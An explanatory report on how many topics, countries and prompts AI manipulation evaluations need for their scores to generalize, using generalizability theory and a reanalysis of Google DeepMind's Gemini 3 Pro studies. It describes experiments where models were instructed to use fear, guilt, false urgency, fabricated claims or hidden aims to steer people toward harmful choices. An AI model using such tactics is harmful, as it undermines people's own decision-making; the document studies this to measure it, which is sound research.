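# How many topics and contexts an AI manipulation evaluation needs before its scores generalize

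## What a manipulation evaluation measures and what its score is taken to mean

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an AI model tries to manipulate people, or succeeds in changing what they believe or do. AI developers, government institutes and university researchers run these tests, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation and published the results in the model's safety documents.

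Someone who reads a manipulation evaluation score usually wants to know how well the model could manipulate people in general. But the test typically covers only a few topics, one or two countries and one set of instructions to the model. The main tools for assessing whether the score holds outside those conditions come from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that traces the variation in scores to its sources.

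### Persuasion and manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports that there is no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it. It traces the competing definitions to four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Google DeepMind's tests use definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a type of manipulation.

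King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives two examples from health care. One model presents facts that help someone make a good decision, and another uses fear to push them into a bad one. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that this distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

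Most of the large datasets measure persuasion. Researchers instruct a model to change people's minds and record how much their views change, without separating changes produced by good evidence from changes produced by fear. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that earlier experiments dealt mainly with persuasion on public policy, among American and British participants. Their own study set out to measure manipulation, but they call its main result "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to honest arguments as well as to manipulative ones. Such results are evidence about manipulation only to the extent that the topics, countries and instructions that increase persuasion also increase manipulation.

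There is little evidence on whether making false claims makes a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one model to argue with fabricated information. It persuaded people no better than the same model did under an ordinary instruction to supply facts. This test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Elsewhere in the same experiments, persuasion and inaccuracy rose together. The instruction to supply facts was the most persuasive of the eight they tried, and it lowered the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.

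*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulation more directly. Some participants used an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful choice, and others used an assistant with the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the first assistant and 41.5% with the second, so the tactics had no visible added effect. But the study had only 233 participants across six groups, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Neither of these studies compares how persuasion and manipulation vary from topic to topic, so using persuasion data as a guide to manipulation is an assumption. It is a fair assumption when estimating how far people's views move, but a much weaker one when estimating how often a model resorts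 to manipulative tactics.

### Efficacy and propensity

A manipulation evaluation can measure efficacy or propensity. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model, compared with a control group. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues treat efficacy as a proxy for harmful outcomes, such as a bad investment, and propensity as a proxy for harm in the process itself, on the view that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even if it fails.

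To measure propensity, a second AI model judged conversation transcripts, checking for eight techniques that included appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, the judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when the instructions told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when the instructions gave the model a hidden goal but did not ask for manipulation. Despite this difference, the model's efficacy, meaning its measured influence, was statistically indistinguishable between the two versions in that domain.

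In the same transcripts, participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs. This correlation isn't enough to conclude that guilt backfires, because a model may well appeal to guilt when a person is already resisting.

Propensity is much cheaper to test because it needs no human participants. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and Gleave (2025) asked one AI model to persuade another that played the user, and an automated judge recorded whether the first model tried. The speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, described automated tests as the most common way of evaluating influence. Such tests can cover many more topics than a human experiment can, but they do not measure whether anyone changes their mind.

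### How an experiment produces a score

Efficacy needs people, and most experiments take them through much the same steps.

1. Each participant reads a statement, such as a policy proposal, and rates their agreement with it, commonly from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns participants at random to a chat with the model or to a control group.
3. In the chat, the model argues for a position that the researchers have given it. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues this took seven turns and nine minutes on average.
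4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. Some researchers then offer a chance to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, sent willing participants to a website where they could sign a real petition with their name and email address, and counted only those who finished.

The score is the average second rating in the chat group minus the average second rating in the control group. If the model argues for a proposal and the chat group averages 62 while the control group averages 50, the score is 12 points. People's answers also shift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as having thought about the question for ten minutes, and the control group is used to remove that shift from the score. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise.

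The score is the difference between a treated group and a control group, so it depends on which control group is used. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had an effect of 10.5 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Compared with people who read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model, the effect was 3.6 points. The first figure is the full effect of being persuaded by the model, and the second is how much talking with it adds to reading its argument.

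Controls differ a great deal between studies, which affects what the scores mean. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over cards that argued for one side. The studies report efficacy as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a participant changes position after the chat divided by the odds after the cards. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards, not that it had no influence. Akbulut and colleagues also caution that the cards on health were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the model scored lowest there. Sabour and colleagues used a helpful AI assistant as their control. In their emotional dilemmas, participants switched to the best option in 28.2% of cases with the helpful assistant and 11.7% with the one that had only a hidden aim. Some of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the helpful assistant improving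 participants' choices.

### What the designer has to choose

The control is one decision among a dozen or so. The table gives the others, with values that researchers have used or could use.

| Choice | What it settles | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The broad area of use | Public policy, finance, health |
| Topic | The particular question argued about | The minimum wage; which of two funds to buy |
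| Side argued | The direction in which the model pushes | For, against, or always against the participant's first answer |
| Participants | Whose minds are at stake | Paid online survey-takers, registered voters |
| Country | Where they live | United Kingdom, United States, India |
| Model | The system under test | One version from one developer, or several |
| Prompt | The instructions to the model | "Be as persuasive as possible"; supply facts; use manipulative tactics |
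| Length | How much the model can say | One message, or two to ten turns |
| Openness | Whether the attempt is plain to see | An open argument, or remarks slipped into ordinary chats |
| Outcome | What counts as influence | A rating, a yes-or-no answer, a signature, a donation |
| Judge | Who labels manipulative techniques | An AI model, trained annotators, experts |

Several of these choices can move a score by as much as the differences between models that evaluations are meant to detect. One is message length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's effect fell by 4.2 points when it was limited to messages of about 50 words, written at human speed, instead of its usual instant replies averaging close to 300 words. Whether the persuasion is open or covert matters even more, at least on the one topic with a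 direct comparison. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert arguments about a universal basic income moved support by about 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21.

The choice of outcome can change which approach looks strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies in their petition experiments. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in their first study, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). With only 15 data points, that estimate is imprecise, and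 the usual approximate confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55. Even so, a ranking by attitudes gives little reason to expect the same ranking by behaviour.

The way researchers code answers can change the ranking of models with similar scores. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured agreement on a five-point scale and then reduced the answers to support or no support. On the minimum wage, xAI's Grok 4 was the weakest of four models on the full scale, but it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by one percentage point on the reduced one. That margin is well within sampling error, so the swap is weak evidence of any difference between the two models.

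A published score comes from a study that fixes most of the conditions in the table at one value each. Velez and colleagues studied one topic in three American states. Even the broadest studies fix many conditions. Akbulut and colleagues covered three domains and three countries but tested one model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* covered 19 models and 707 political topics, but only with British adults. Fixing a condition is often good practice because it makes for a clean comparison, but the data then contain no information about how the score would change if that condition did.

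### Fourteen points, and then what?

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer tests a model for manipulation on one topic, whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Two thousand British adults take part, and the model scores 14 points, with a margin of error of 2. The difficulty is predicting from this result what the model would score on another topic, such as lowering the voting age to 16.

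The margin of error reflects only chance variation in who took part, and it applies only to the score on road charging. Recruiting eight thousand people would halve it, but the reader would know no more about the voting age than before. To predict the score on another topic, the reader needs to know how much the model's scores vary across topics. A score of 14 is a good forecast for the next topic if most topics would give between 12 and 16 points, but a very poor one if they range from 4 to 24. A study with one topic would produce the same result, 14 plus or minus 2, in either case.

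Comparing models is harder still. Suppose another model scores 11 on road charging. It may be less persuasive in general, or it may just be less persuasive on transport and more persuasive on voting. The same problem applies to every other row of the table, including country and prompt.

Which of these sources of variation are largest? How many topics, countries, prompts and other conditions does a study need to cover before its score holds for conditions it left out? And what can results from a single domain establish about a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards?

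## How generalizability theory divides a score into its sources

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where examiners face the same difficulty as the developer who tested only road charging. A pupil writes one essay, one teacher marks it, and the school wants to know how well the pupil writes. The mark might have been different with another question or another teacher.

Classical test theory, the older approach, splits a mark into a true score and a single error term. That term combines the choice of question, the strictness of the marker and everything else, so testers can't tell from it whether to set more questions or hire more markers. Generalizability theory gives each source of error its own term. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out in full in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*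 (2001) is the most extensive later treatment. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) explains that the arithmetic comes from analysis of variance, a standard way of splitting variation among its causes. The aim is to estimate how much variation each source contributes, not to test whether its effect is statistically significant.

### Objects, facets and the two kinds of study

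An analyst first chooses the object of measurement, the thing the score is meant to describe. In schools this is usually a pupil, but Brennan points out in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* that evaluation studies often measure whole classes, with the pupils as part of the measuring conditions. Similarly, in a manipulation evaluation, the object is the AI model, and the people who talk to it are part of the conditions.

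Facets are the other kinds of condition that can vary, such as topic, prompt and country. Road charging and the voting age are two conditions of the topic facet. An object's universe score is its average over all the conditions that a claim covers, and it replaces the true score in this theory. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that there is no single true score to find, because investigators decide which conditions the claim covers. A model therefore has one universe score for "British political topics" and a different one for "any topic in any country".

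The analysis has two stages. The first, a generalizability study (G study), measures several objects under several conditions of each facet and estimates how much variance comes from each source. These amounts are called variance components. A variance is a squared standard deviation, so if the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance component for models is 4. The second stage, a decision study (D study), uses the components to predict, without new data, how precise an evaluation with other numbers of topics or prompts would be.

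Researchers have recently begun to apply the theory to AI models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks of AI agents, with tasks and scaffolds among the facets. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) did the same for safety scores on four benchmarks and four scaffolds. Estimates can be rough with so few conditions. The study's reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

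### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every model argues about every topic, while in a nested design each model has its own topics. A crossed design makes models easier to compare, because an easy topic raises every model's score without changing the ranking. But if one developer tests its model on road charging and another tests its model on the voting age, the difference between the two scores includes any difference in difficulty between the topics, and no analysis of those two scores can separate that from the difference between the models.

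Crossed designs are also better for G studies because an analyst can use crossed data to work out how a nested design would perform, but cannot do the reverse with nested data.

Most human experiments combine crossing and nesting. Suppose each model argues about every topic under every prompt, and a different group of participants talks to the model in each combination. Models (m), topics (t) and prompts (q) are then crossed, and participants (p) are nested within the combinations. In the theory's notation, this design is p:(m × t × q), and it has eight variance components.

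| Component | What it captures | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Lasting differences between models | One model persuades more than another on the average topic |
| σ²(t) | Differences between topics | People move more on road charging than on the voting age, whichever model they talk to |
| σ²(q) | Differences between prompts | An instruction to supply facts raises every model's score |
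| σ²(mt) | Model-topic interaction | One model is better on transport, another on voting |
| σ²(mq) | Model-prompt interaction | One model gains more than the others from the instruction to supply facts |
| σ²(tq) | Topic-prompt interaction | Supplying facts helps all models, but mostly on the minimum wage |
| σ²(mtq) | Three-way interaction | One model does unusually well with one prompt on one topic |
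| σ²(p:mtq) | Participants, and everything unexplained | People who had the same kind of chat end with different ratings |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the same layout to AI models' marking of language learners' writing. The learner's text is the object of measurement, and repeated runs take the place of participants.

If all the models share a control group, chance variation in that group moves all their scores together and cannot change their order. With a separate control group for each model, this variation would add to the participant component instead.

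### Relative and absolute error

A score averaged over many conditions is more precise than a score from one. A D study divides each component by the number of conditions in the average. Let n_t be the number of topics, n_q the number of prompts and n_p the number of participants in each combination.

Relative error is the error that can change how models rank. It contains every component that involves the model together with something else:

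σ²(δ) = σ²(mt)/n_t + σ²(mq)/n_q + σ²(mtq)/(n_t n_q) + σ²(p:mtq)/(n_t n_q n_p)

Absolute error also includes whatever shifts all the models up or down together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/n_t + σ²(q)/n_q + σ²(tq)/(n_t n_q)

An evaluator needs the relative error to judge which of two models is more persuasive, but the absolute error to judge whether a model moves people by more than 10 points. The second judgment needs the absolute error because happening to choose easy topics would raise every model's score.

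Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which is the share of variance that belongs to the models:

Generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

The dependability coefficient can never be the higher of the two, since absolute error includes all of the relative error. (A variant of it applies to decisions about a particular cut-off score.)

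Both coefficients depend on which models are compared. Five nearly identical models will give a low coefficient even in a very precise study, because the models barely differ. Adding one very weak model would raise the coefficient without making any score more accurate. This is one reason to follow Brennan's advice and report the error variances next to the coefficients. The square root of the absolute error variance is in the same units as the score, so a reader can compare it with the distance between a model's score and a threshold.

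A study of a single model cannot estimate σ²(m), so it cannot produce a coefficient or show how the model would rank against others. It can still estimate much of the absolute error. The model's scores will vary from topic to topic partly because some topics are easier for every model and partly because some suit this model. A single-model study cannot separate these two sources, but both count as absolute error, so their sum is enough to calculate a margin of error for the model's average score.

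### Why more participants help only up to a point

The number of participants in each combination, n_p, appears only in the last term of the relative error, so recruiting more people shrinks that term but not the other three.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance components on a 0-to-100 scale are 4 for models, 4 for the model-topic interaction, 2 for the model-prompt interaction, 2 for the three-way interaction and 500 for participants. Scores within a group then have a standard deviation of about 22 points because of differences between participants. The models share a control group.

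| Topics | Prompts | Participants per combination | Participants per model | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.10 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.73 |

Quadrupling the number of participants barely changes the coefficient, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.33. Spreading the original thousand participants over ten topics and four prompts more than doubles the coefficient. The participant component is by far the largest of the five, but even the design with one topic and one prompt divides it by 1,000. The model-topic interaction is divided by the number of topics, so with one topic it stays at full size.

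Spreading the same number of people across more topics and prompts also does not increase the last term. The product n_t n_q n_p is the total number of participants per model, so that term is 0.5 for a thousand people however the researcher arranges them. Breadth does require more work to write and check the extra topics and prompts.

Hardy and colleagues prove that adding tasks to a benchmark can never raise a coefficient above a ceiling set by the other facets. For the leaderboard they studied, they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most about 0.10, because the leaderboard covers so few scaffolds.

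### A worked example

The standard teaching example is a writing test. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives hypothetical results from a G study in which each person writes on several tasks and the same raters mark all the answers. In an AI evaluation, the persons correspond to models, the tasks to topics and the raters to prompts. The table shows the calculation for a test with four tasks and two raters.

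| Source | Component | Divide by | Result | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | Universe score |
| Task | 0.06 | 4 | 0.015 | Absolute error only |
| Rater | 0.02 | 2 | 0.010 | Absolute error only |
| Person-task | 0.15 | 4 | 0.0375 | Both errors |
| Person-rater | 0.04 | 2 | 0.020 | Both errors |
| Task-rater | 0.00 | 8 | 0.000 | Absolute error only |
| Remainder | 0.12 | 8 | 0.015 | Both errors |

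The relative error variance is 0.0375 + 0.020 + 0.015 = 0.0725, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0725), or about 0.78. Adding the task, rater and task-rater terms gives an absolute error variance of 0.0975 and a dependability coefficient of about 0.72.

If the examiner doubled the number of marks, eight tasks with two raters would raise the generalizability coefficient to about 0.84, while four tasks with four raters would raise it to about 0.82. Adding tasks helps more because people's relative scores vary much more from task to task (0.15) than from rater to rater (0.04). With four tasks, no number of raters could raise the coefficient above 0.87.

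Classical test theory does not capture this difference. Its Spearman-Brown formula for doubling the length of a test gives 0.87 in both cases. Brennan explains that the formula halves all of the error, whereas doubling the tasks leaves the person-rater term unchanged.

The examiner could also keep the same number of marks and use a different pair of raters for each task. The test would then involve eight raters instead of two, and the coefficient would rise from 0.78 to 0.81. Similarly, a manipulation evaluation could use new prompt wordings for each topic instead of reusing the same two throughout. This improves a D study with little extra work, though a G study still needs some prompts shared across topics to separate the components.

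The imbalance can be much larger in real data. Brennan reanalyses a Californian science assessment in which pupils rotated through five practical tasks and three raters marked each one. The raters hardly differed, but pupils who did well on one task often did badly on another. The person-task variance component was 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for pupils. With five tasks and three raters, the dependability coefficient is 0.70 and each pupil needs 15 marks. With ten tasks and one rater, it rises to 0.80 and each pupil needs 10 marks.

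### What happens when a study has only one condition

All these calculations need a G study with at least two conditions of each facet. Many studies have only one condition of some facet, which makes the measurement look more reliable than it is. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one".

Suppose, using the NCME figures, that the writing test has one task and two raters. People score well if they are good writers in general or if this particular task suits them. With only one task, the analyst cannot separate these two effects, so the person component comes out as 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The visible error is 0.04/2 + 0.12/2 = 0.08, and the coefficient appears to be 0.40/0.48, or 0.83. For a claim about writing in general, the 0.15 is error, so the correct coefficient is 0.25/0.48, or 0.52.

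More raters would make this worse. With ten of them the apparent coefficient climbs to 0.96, while the correct one reaches only 0.60.

Now suppose that a manipulation evaluation compares several models on several topics, all of them in finance. The study can estimate how models vary across financial topics, but some models may be better at influencing people about money than about health. Call this model-domain interaction σ²(md). The analysis counts it as part of the models' own ability:

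Apparent coefficient = [σ²(m) + σ²(md)] / [σ²(m) + σ²(md) + visible error]

Correct coefficient for a claim about all domains = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(md) + visible error]

The two coefficients have the same denominator, but the apparent one also includes σ²(md) in its numerator. If σ²(md) is as large as σ²(m), the apparent coefficient is twice the correct one. The analyst could not detect this from the finance data, because a study of a single domain cannot estimate σ²(md). Using a single country or a single prompt inflates the coefficient in the same way.

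Repeating the study does not help if each repetition has the same flaw. Brennan's example is a testing company that reports high agreement between two raters in many separate analyses, each with a different essay question. Each result includes the person-question interaction in the numerator, and so does their average. Similarly, separate reliability analyses of ten domains could each give a coefficient above 0.9 without showing whether the models rank in the same order across domains.

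The remedy is to test the same models in at least two domains and analyse the results together. A smaller study alongside the main one may be enough for a rough estimate of the interaction. If no such study is done, Brennan suggests reporting a range of possible values for the coefficient instead of a single figure.

### When to treat a facet as fixed

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, and fixed if the claim covers only those conditions. One condition is enough when the claim covers only that one. A practical test of whether topic is random is whether someone repeating the study could use different topics and still measure the same thing. If they would have to use the same topics, it is fixed.

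Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the object of measurement from the error variance to the universe score variance. In the NCME example with four tasks and two raters, fixing the task facet moves the person-task term of 0.0375. The universe score variance becomes 0.2875, the relative error falls to 0.035, and the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.78 to 0.89 with the same data. The higher coefficient is correct only for the claim that these people write well on these four tasks, not for the broader claim that they write well.

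The arithmetic is the same whether a researcher fixes a facet on purpose or ends up with one condition by accident. Fixing a facet is legitimate when the published claim is as narrow as the data. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang found that the dependability of marks for Norwegian schoolchildren's writing rose from 0.89 to 0.95 when they treated the eight rating scales as fixed. They warn against fixing a facet just to get a better number.

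The difference can be far larger for AI systems. When Hardy and colleagues ranked each combination of model and scaffold, the coefficients on their benchmarks ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. When they ranked the underlying models and counted the choice of scaffold as a source of error, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A company choosing a finished product can rely on the first set, but finding out which model is more capable requires the second.

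In a manipulation evaluation, whether to treat a facet as fixed or random depends on the facet and on who is asking. A regulator responsible only for Britain can treat country as fixed. A developer can treat the prompt as fixed when testing how one product behaves under the instructions it ships with. But the prompt has to be random in a test for misuse, because people who want to manipulate others will write their own. Topic should nearly always be random, since hardly anyone cares about a model's influence on only one topic, such as road charging.

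Domain is the hardest source to classify as fixed or random. A claim that a model has little influence over people's financial and health decisions treats domain as fixed, because it is limited to those two domains. The claim that the model is not dangerously manipulative also covers domains that nobody has tested, so domain must be treated as random. Evaluators who test two domains and then make this broader claim understate their error.

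Researchers can treat a facet such as topic as random even if they pick the topics by hand, as they usually do. Brennan concedes that the assumption of random sampling is seldom literally true, but he considers it a useful idealisation. The results extend to topics like those in the study. If the researchers chose only topics on which people have weak opinions, the variance components may be badly wrong for abortion or immigration.

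At least one facet has to be random. If all of them were fixed, every repetition would use identical conditions and the error would be zero by definition, but every real measurement has some error.

An average over fixed conditions can also hide large differences between them. A model that moves people by 20 points in finance and 0 in health has the same average as one that moves them by 10 in each. Multivariate generalizability theory estimates a separate universe score for each fixed condition, and the correlations between these scores after removing measurement error. Huebner and colleagues found that these correlations ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 between pairs of their eight rating scales. If models' scores in finance and health had a correlation near 1, their ranking in one domain would be a good guide to their ranking in the other. Estimating that correlation requires a fair number of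 models, each tested in both domains.

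## Google DeepMind's nine studies in three domains and three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with one experiment for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. This is one of the few human studies that vary both domain and country, and its results give a rough idea of how much the domain matters but almost no information about how much the country does.

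### What the participants did

A computer assigned about a third of participants to each of three groups. The control group turned over six cards that favoured one side of a decision. The other two groups chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. Under "explicit steering", the model had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", it had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

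The decision, the cards and the actions on offer were different in each domain.

| Domain | Decision | Supposed source of the cards | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose one of three national policies, assigned at random | Top Google Search results | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
| Finance | Split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Financial analysts | Ask to see a professional adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the plan |
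| Health | Choose between a stronger supplement with more risk and a gentler one | Focus-group reviews | Consult a health adviser | Give up some bonus for a trial supply |

The policies were real issues, but the researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations asking for donations.

Akbulut and colleagues counted four outcomes. Two are the actions in the table, and the other two are changes in belief. People who started out exactly neutral, or already leaning the way the model or cards were pushing, counted as having a "strengthened belief" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the opposite side counted as having a "flipped belief" if they crossed the midpoint.

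### Finance strongest, health weakest

The table gives the odds ratios from the appendices (1 means no better than the cards), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
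| Flipped belief | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Action in principle | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Action with money | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
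| | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model did best on beliefs in finance and worst in health, where the non-explicit version was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The order is less clear for actions, since public policy has the highest ratios for action in principle and the finance intervals for that outcome include 1.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of the three domains is highly predictive of the others. King goes further in the company's announcement, writing that success in one domain does not predict success in another. Because the studies tested only one model, these conclusions can only be about the level of its scores. Someone who knew that Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.44 in finance would not have guessed that it scored 1.42 in health. The results don't show whether a model that beats its rivals in finance would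 also beat them in health, which a developer comparing two models needs to know.

### How much of the difference comes from the cards

The table uses the raw counts published by Akbulut and colleagues to give the percentage of eligible people in each group whose belief strengthened or flipped. These percentages show how much their caveat about the unusually persuasive health cards matters.

| Outcome | Group | Finance | Public policy | Health |
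|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit steering | 49% | 56% | 59% |
| | Non-explicit steering | 42% | 55% | 50% |
| | Cards | 17% | 47% | 58% |
| Flipped belief | Explicit steering | 65% | 49% | 55% |
| | Non-explicit steering | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| | Cards | 35% | 31% | 46% |

Under explicit steering, strengthened beliefs were most common in health and least common in finance, the reverse of the order in the odds ratios. Finance's odds ratio of 4.76 is high largely because the cards used for comparison strengthened only 17% of beliefs. If the finance cards had strengthened beliefs as often as the health cards did, the same conversations would have produced an odds ratio of about 0.7.

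The results on flipped beliefs better support the claim that finance is the strongest domain. Finance has the highest percentage of flipped beliefs in both chat groups, and its cards were only slightly more effective than those on public policy. The claim that health is the weakest domain has less support, because explicit steering flipped more beliefs in health than in public policy and scored lower only because of the control.

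The cards' effects may have differed because of how the researchers presented them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reviews from a focus group appealed to people more than analysts' opinions or search results did. A fourth group that saw no persuasive material would have shown how far each set of cards moved people, and would have given the researchers the same kind of baseline for the model in every domain.

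The two chat groups can be compared without the cards, because both talked to the same model. In health, explicit steering flipped 55% of beliefs and non-explicit steering flipped 41%. The gap was only 3 percentage points in finance and about as small in public policy. The odds ratio between explicit and non-explicit steering is 1.79 in health and 1.13 in finance, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors on the published counts. This is decent evidence that the prompt's effect depends on the domain. A team that compared the two prompts only on public policy would have concluded that the instruction to manipulate hardly mattered.

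The model may also have behaved differently in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it stick more closely to its instructions on medical subjects, which made the conversations duller. Consistent with this, participants rated the non-explicit version's helpfulness at 2.71 on a five-point scale in health, compared with 3.90 in finance and 4.25 in public policy, and they found it most repetitive in health. If Gemini 3 Pro's safety training explains its low health score, a model from another developer might score much higher in that domain.

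### What three domains say about a fourth

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the variance component for domains. Odds ratios are multiplicative, so the calculation uses their logarithms. For flipped beliefs under explicit steering, these are 0.74 in public policy, 1.24 in finance and 0.35 in health. Their variance is 0.20, of which sampling error accounts for about 0.02. The remaining 0.18 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.42, so a typical domain's odds ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 1.5.

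The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.79 for strengthened beliefs but less than 0.1 for each of the two actions. The weak finance cards inflate the figure for beliefs. The model's effect on behaviour showed little sign of varying between domains, but it was small in all of them, which left little room for variation.

These estimates are very imprecise because they come from only three domains. The usual 95% interval for a standard deviation based on three values runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as contexts they did not test. If the log odds ratios follow a normal distribution across domains, a 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio for flipped beliefs in one of those contexts runs from 0.24 to about 20, so the model could be far less or far more persuasive than a set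 of cards. Even with unlimited participants in the original three domains, the interval would narrow only to about 0.3 to 18.

### What the country tests detect

To compare countries, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether each outcome was equally common in the UK, the US and India. They ran 12 such tests, one for each outcome in each domain, and found a significant difference in every one. They then compared the countries in pairs. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the US were more alike: the appendix lists 12 comparisons between them, of which 7 were not significant. (The main text gives this as 9 out of 14, which does not match the appendix.)

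The researchers conclude from these results that findings about manipulation in one country do not necessarily generalize to another. That may well be true, but the tests are weak evidence for it because each one pools all three groups, including the third of participants who never talked to the model. Suppose 30% of British participants and 50% of Indian participants donate, whether they chatted with the model or read the cards. The test would show a large difference between the countries, even though the model had no more influence than the cards in either.

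Showing that the model's effect differs between countries would require an odds ratio for each country or a test of the interaction between country and group. The appendices contain neither. Within each domain, they break down the counts by group and chart the outcomes by country, but they do not break down outcomes by both group and country. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, and anyone with those data could run the interaction test in minutes.

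In public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than participants in the other two countries to take both kinds of action, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This may be an effect of the model, which perhaps influenced their behaviour more than their opinions, or they may have been readier to sign and pay regardless of what they had read. The pooled results fit both explanations.

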